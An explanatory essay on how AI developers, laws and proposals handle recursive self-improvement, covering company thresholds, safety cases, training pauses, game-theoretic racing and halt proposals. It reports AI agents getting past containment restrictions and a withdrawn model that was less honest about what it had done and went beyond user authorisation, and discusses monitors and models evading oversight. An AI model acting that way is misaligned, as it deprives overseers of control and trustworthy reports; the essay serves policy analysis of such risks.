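The leading AI companies have written their own policies on dangerous capabilities. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these policies and found that they set conditions for halting development if precautions were too weak. The table gives the highest thresholds for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February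 2026).

| Company | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI researcher better than any human one, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | A response plan, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use | Internal safety councils |
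| Anthropic | AI could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or has helped to double the pace of progress | Stronger precautions and public reports | Senior executives, the board and a trust that elects some of its members |

Each company has one trigger for AI that can replace researchers and another for a faster pace of progress. It tests for the first with research tasks and for the second by measuring its own progress.

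Anthropic's threshold for pace is twice the normal pace, while OpenAI's is five times the pace of 2024, and its framework gives the example of a new generation of models in four weeks. A developer that needs six weeks to test a model would have been falling behind for months before this trigger applied. OpenAI's other trigger might apply sooner, but a fivefold speed-up is too high a threshold to protect time for testing.

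The people who judge the test results mostly work for the AI company or sit on its board. For example, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Google DeepMind's own councils approve its response plans. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first say publicly that it is doing so.

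### Anthropic's policy and the threshold it has met

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic will no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

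The new policy relies on a published plan for safety work and on risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety but decides what counts as one. He also thinks the reports are too infrequent for a company that releases a model about every two months. The second objection is weaker, because Anthropic also promises to update its report when it releases a model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model requires an update.

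The acceleration threshold became a practical matter in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the prospectus. On November 2 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. That statement is compatible with the November 10 one, which is about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

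Anthropic measures the doubling against the pace it would expect without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a doubling.

Counting expectations makes sense because measurements of pace come late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check this forecast. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

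Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, and the policy sets no test that the next model must pass before work on it continues. The policy calls for recording all critical development work, using AI to search the records for misconduct by staff or AI systems, improving security, and testing alignment more systematically. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On November 10 it was still working out what the decision implied.

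### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with one main claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company". The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, a reader can see which claims depended on it.

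Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain prohibited offshore installations from operating until a regulator had accepted a safety case from the operator.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* applied the idea to the development of AI systems as well as their deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

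The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed guidelines. They say developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level above which they will not proceed. Developers should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitoring system that can pause training automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that models must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

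This is closer to what the testing window requires than a test before release is. Training can make earlier results out of date, so it makes sense to require new evidence before training continues. The main weakness is that OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it. Its advisory group and board committee may review the decision, but neither is independent in the way Britain's offshore regulator is.

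### Red lines and laws

Some people would rather prohibit certain kinds of self-improvement outright. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule also covered creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

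The statement does not define what counts as approval. On a strict reading, the Darwin Gödel Machine crossed the red line in 2025, because an automatic rule approved each change to its code. On a loose reading, even a very fast process is acceptable if someone signs a form at the end of each round. To be useful as a rule, the red line would have to specify which changes need approval and what evidence the approver must see.

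Current laws mostly require companies to write and follow their own safety plans. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. According to thezvi, both laws are based on company policies such as Anthropic's. Neither law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before going further.

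Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its most serious risks to be acceptable. They decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026.

Laws should cover internal use because a company can use a system to speed up AI research long before releasing it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

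Sarma and colleagues think internal use is already a security problem because AI research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could influence later systems. They recommend policies that would work well whether self-improvement arrives quickly or slowly. They found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power it gets for its own experiments, or how many improvements come from its ideas. A law with a threshold based on automation would need these figures, which would be useful even if the threshold were never reached.

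In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing for risks including those of automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Without such a law, much still depends on whether companies stop voluntarily.

### Whether developers stopped in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, it paused training on its most capable models. The pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got past restrictions meant to contain them. The August pause also followed early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might cross the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity.

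Late in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal disposition tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised.

However, the decision was easier because OpenAI had released the previous model less than a month earlier and hoped to train the same base model further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with an unsafe model that customers wanted.

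The training pauses are better evidence because they set back OpenAI's work. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had significantly delayed research, and it estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also introduced a rule with all four necessary parts. If monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

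The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. The company paused the general release of new frontier models as well. Amodei said the delay was not caused by an incident and had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

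Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The delay also wasn't new, since Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned postponing pretraining by more than a month. But the prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

So companies do stop, at least for weeks at a time. They cited incidents, security and poor test results as reasons, rather than a threshold for self-improvement. A company that waits for an incident may wait too long, especially if the first serious one can't be undone.

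### When a rival faces the same choice

Companies often say they can't stop alone. OpenAI used this argument when it proposed shared safety thresholds for all leading developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or how a model would pass.

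People often describe this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer uses a simple game to examine whether that is right. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player that starts it gains 1. Each RSI process also causes expected damage d to both players, no matter who started it. A player's results are:

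| | Rival starts | Rival does not start |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2d | 1 − d |
| Player does not start | −d | 0 |

Starting adds 1 − d to a player's result whatever the rival does, so a player should start if d is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2d, which is less than 0 if d is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when d is between 1/2 and 1. At d = 3/4, for example, both players start and each loses 1/2, although each would have got 0 if neither had started.

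At d = 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2, so there is no dilemma. At d = 3/2, starting RSI does a player more harm than good, even if the rival has already started, so neither player should start, even without an agreement.

This version assumes that two processes do twice as much damage as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which either every RSI process ends in disaster or none does. A second process then adds no damage, so each player gets 1 − d if both start. At d = 3/2, a player whose rival starts loses 1/2 by starting too and 3/2 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the player loses 1/2 by starting and nothing by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

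Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down whatever the other does, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. He thinks sensible people would both end up lighting candles only through habit, for instance if they had always used tiny candles and suddenly only huge ones were available. AI companies may likewise expect each other to start RSI because they have all kept going until now.

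Conitzer suspects the truth lies between the two extremes. The table adds a middle case in which the second process causes half as much damage as the first.

| Damage d from one process | Second adds as much again | Second adds half as much | Second adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and gain |
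| 1.5 | Neither starts | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |
| 3 | Neither starts | Neither starts | Stag Hunt |

The type of game affects which rules could work. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep its promise if it is confident the other will, so inspections may be enough. A promise to stop if rivals do is reasonable in a Stag Hunt, but it achieves little if nobody can check whether the rivals have stopped.

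The game assumes that both players agree on d. If one company thinks d is 1/4, it will start whatever its rival does, even if it can inspect the rival. Evidence about the danger could change its mind, which is another reason to run informative tests before anyone has to choose.

### A list of conditions for going ahead

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. The group had to specify when going ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI) would make sense. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions. The others filled a spreadsheet with them over two sessions.

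Some of the conditions were fairly concrete, such as making the world's computers less vulnerable to attack. Others were much harder to test, such as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

He believes the conditions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. RSI might produce a much stronger version of present AI that still acts mainly through computers. It might produce AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. Or it might produce AI that thinks in terms people can't understand, so they couldn't give a meaningful opinion on its choices. Better computer security would help with the first outcome but do little against the last.

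Conitzer concludes that people should first learn to think clearly about what recursive self-improvement (RSI) might lead to. That requirement is reasonable for deciding whether to let RSI run freely, but too demanding as a condition for every smaller step. A developer doesn't need to settle what a superintelligence would be like to decide what evidence it needs before an AI agent edits its own scaffold.

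### Halting, waiting or continuing

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that researchers are not on course to solve alignment in time. They propose that the United States and China lead a halt to AI development until it can go ahead safely, which might take decades.

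The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, or four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these would allow more capable models within the same limit.

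Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to be international because an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They admit that their plan would sacrifice some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

A halt would protect the testing window better than any company policy. People could study existing models for years without stronger ones arriving. However, they could not run experiments that require more capable systems. Limits on training also would not by themselves stop an existing model from improving its scaffold, and better algorithms would weaken those limits. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations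 at the start.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional, argues against restricting AI-assisted research. He agrees that people must keep practical control over AI development and supports laws to ensure this. He would also require outside evaluators inside the largest companies, disclosure of worrying incidents, strong security and audits of safety practices. But he thinks banning the use of AI to improve AI would be a mistake, since many technologies have developed by being used to improve themselves. He argues that a ban could hold back medicine and new materials, and would deprive companies of AI tools they use to monitor agents, find security flaws and study alignment.

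Ball is right that a complete ban would prevent useful safety work, but his rules protect human control more than time for testing. He accepts that AI under human direction could greatly speed up progress within about a year, which could leave no time for testing even with people in charge.

Amodei takes a position between these two. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

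A six-week round of tests would fit within a wait of 60 to 90 days, but not within 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that dangerous levels of ability are still six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days add up to only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months if each generation depended on the one before.

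The delay could be less effective in practice because people and older models would keep doing research. If a company finished a model every 45 days and waited 90 days before using each one, its newest usable model would be two generations old, but it could still finish a new model every 45 days. Anthropic's rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety, which can be hard to separate from work on capabilities.

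A waiting period also doesn't require anyone to use the time for testing. Amodei's proposed legislation includes tests, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that these will achieve much unless the law gives them real force. The law could do that by ending the wait only when the tests are complete and someone outside the company has accepted the results.
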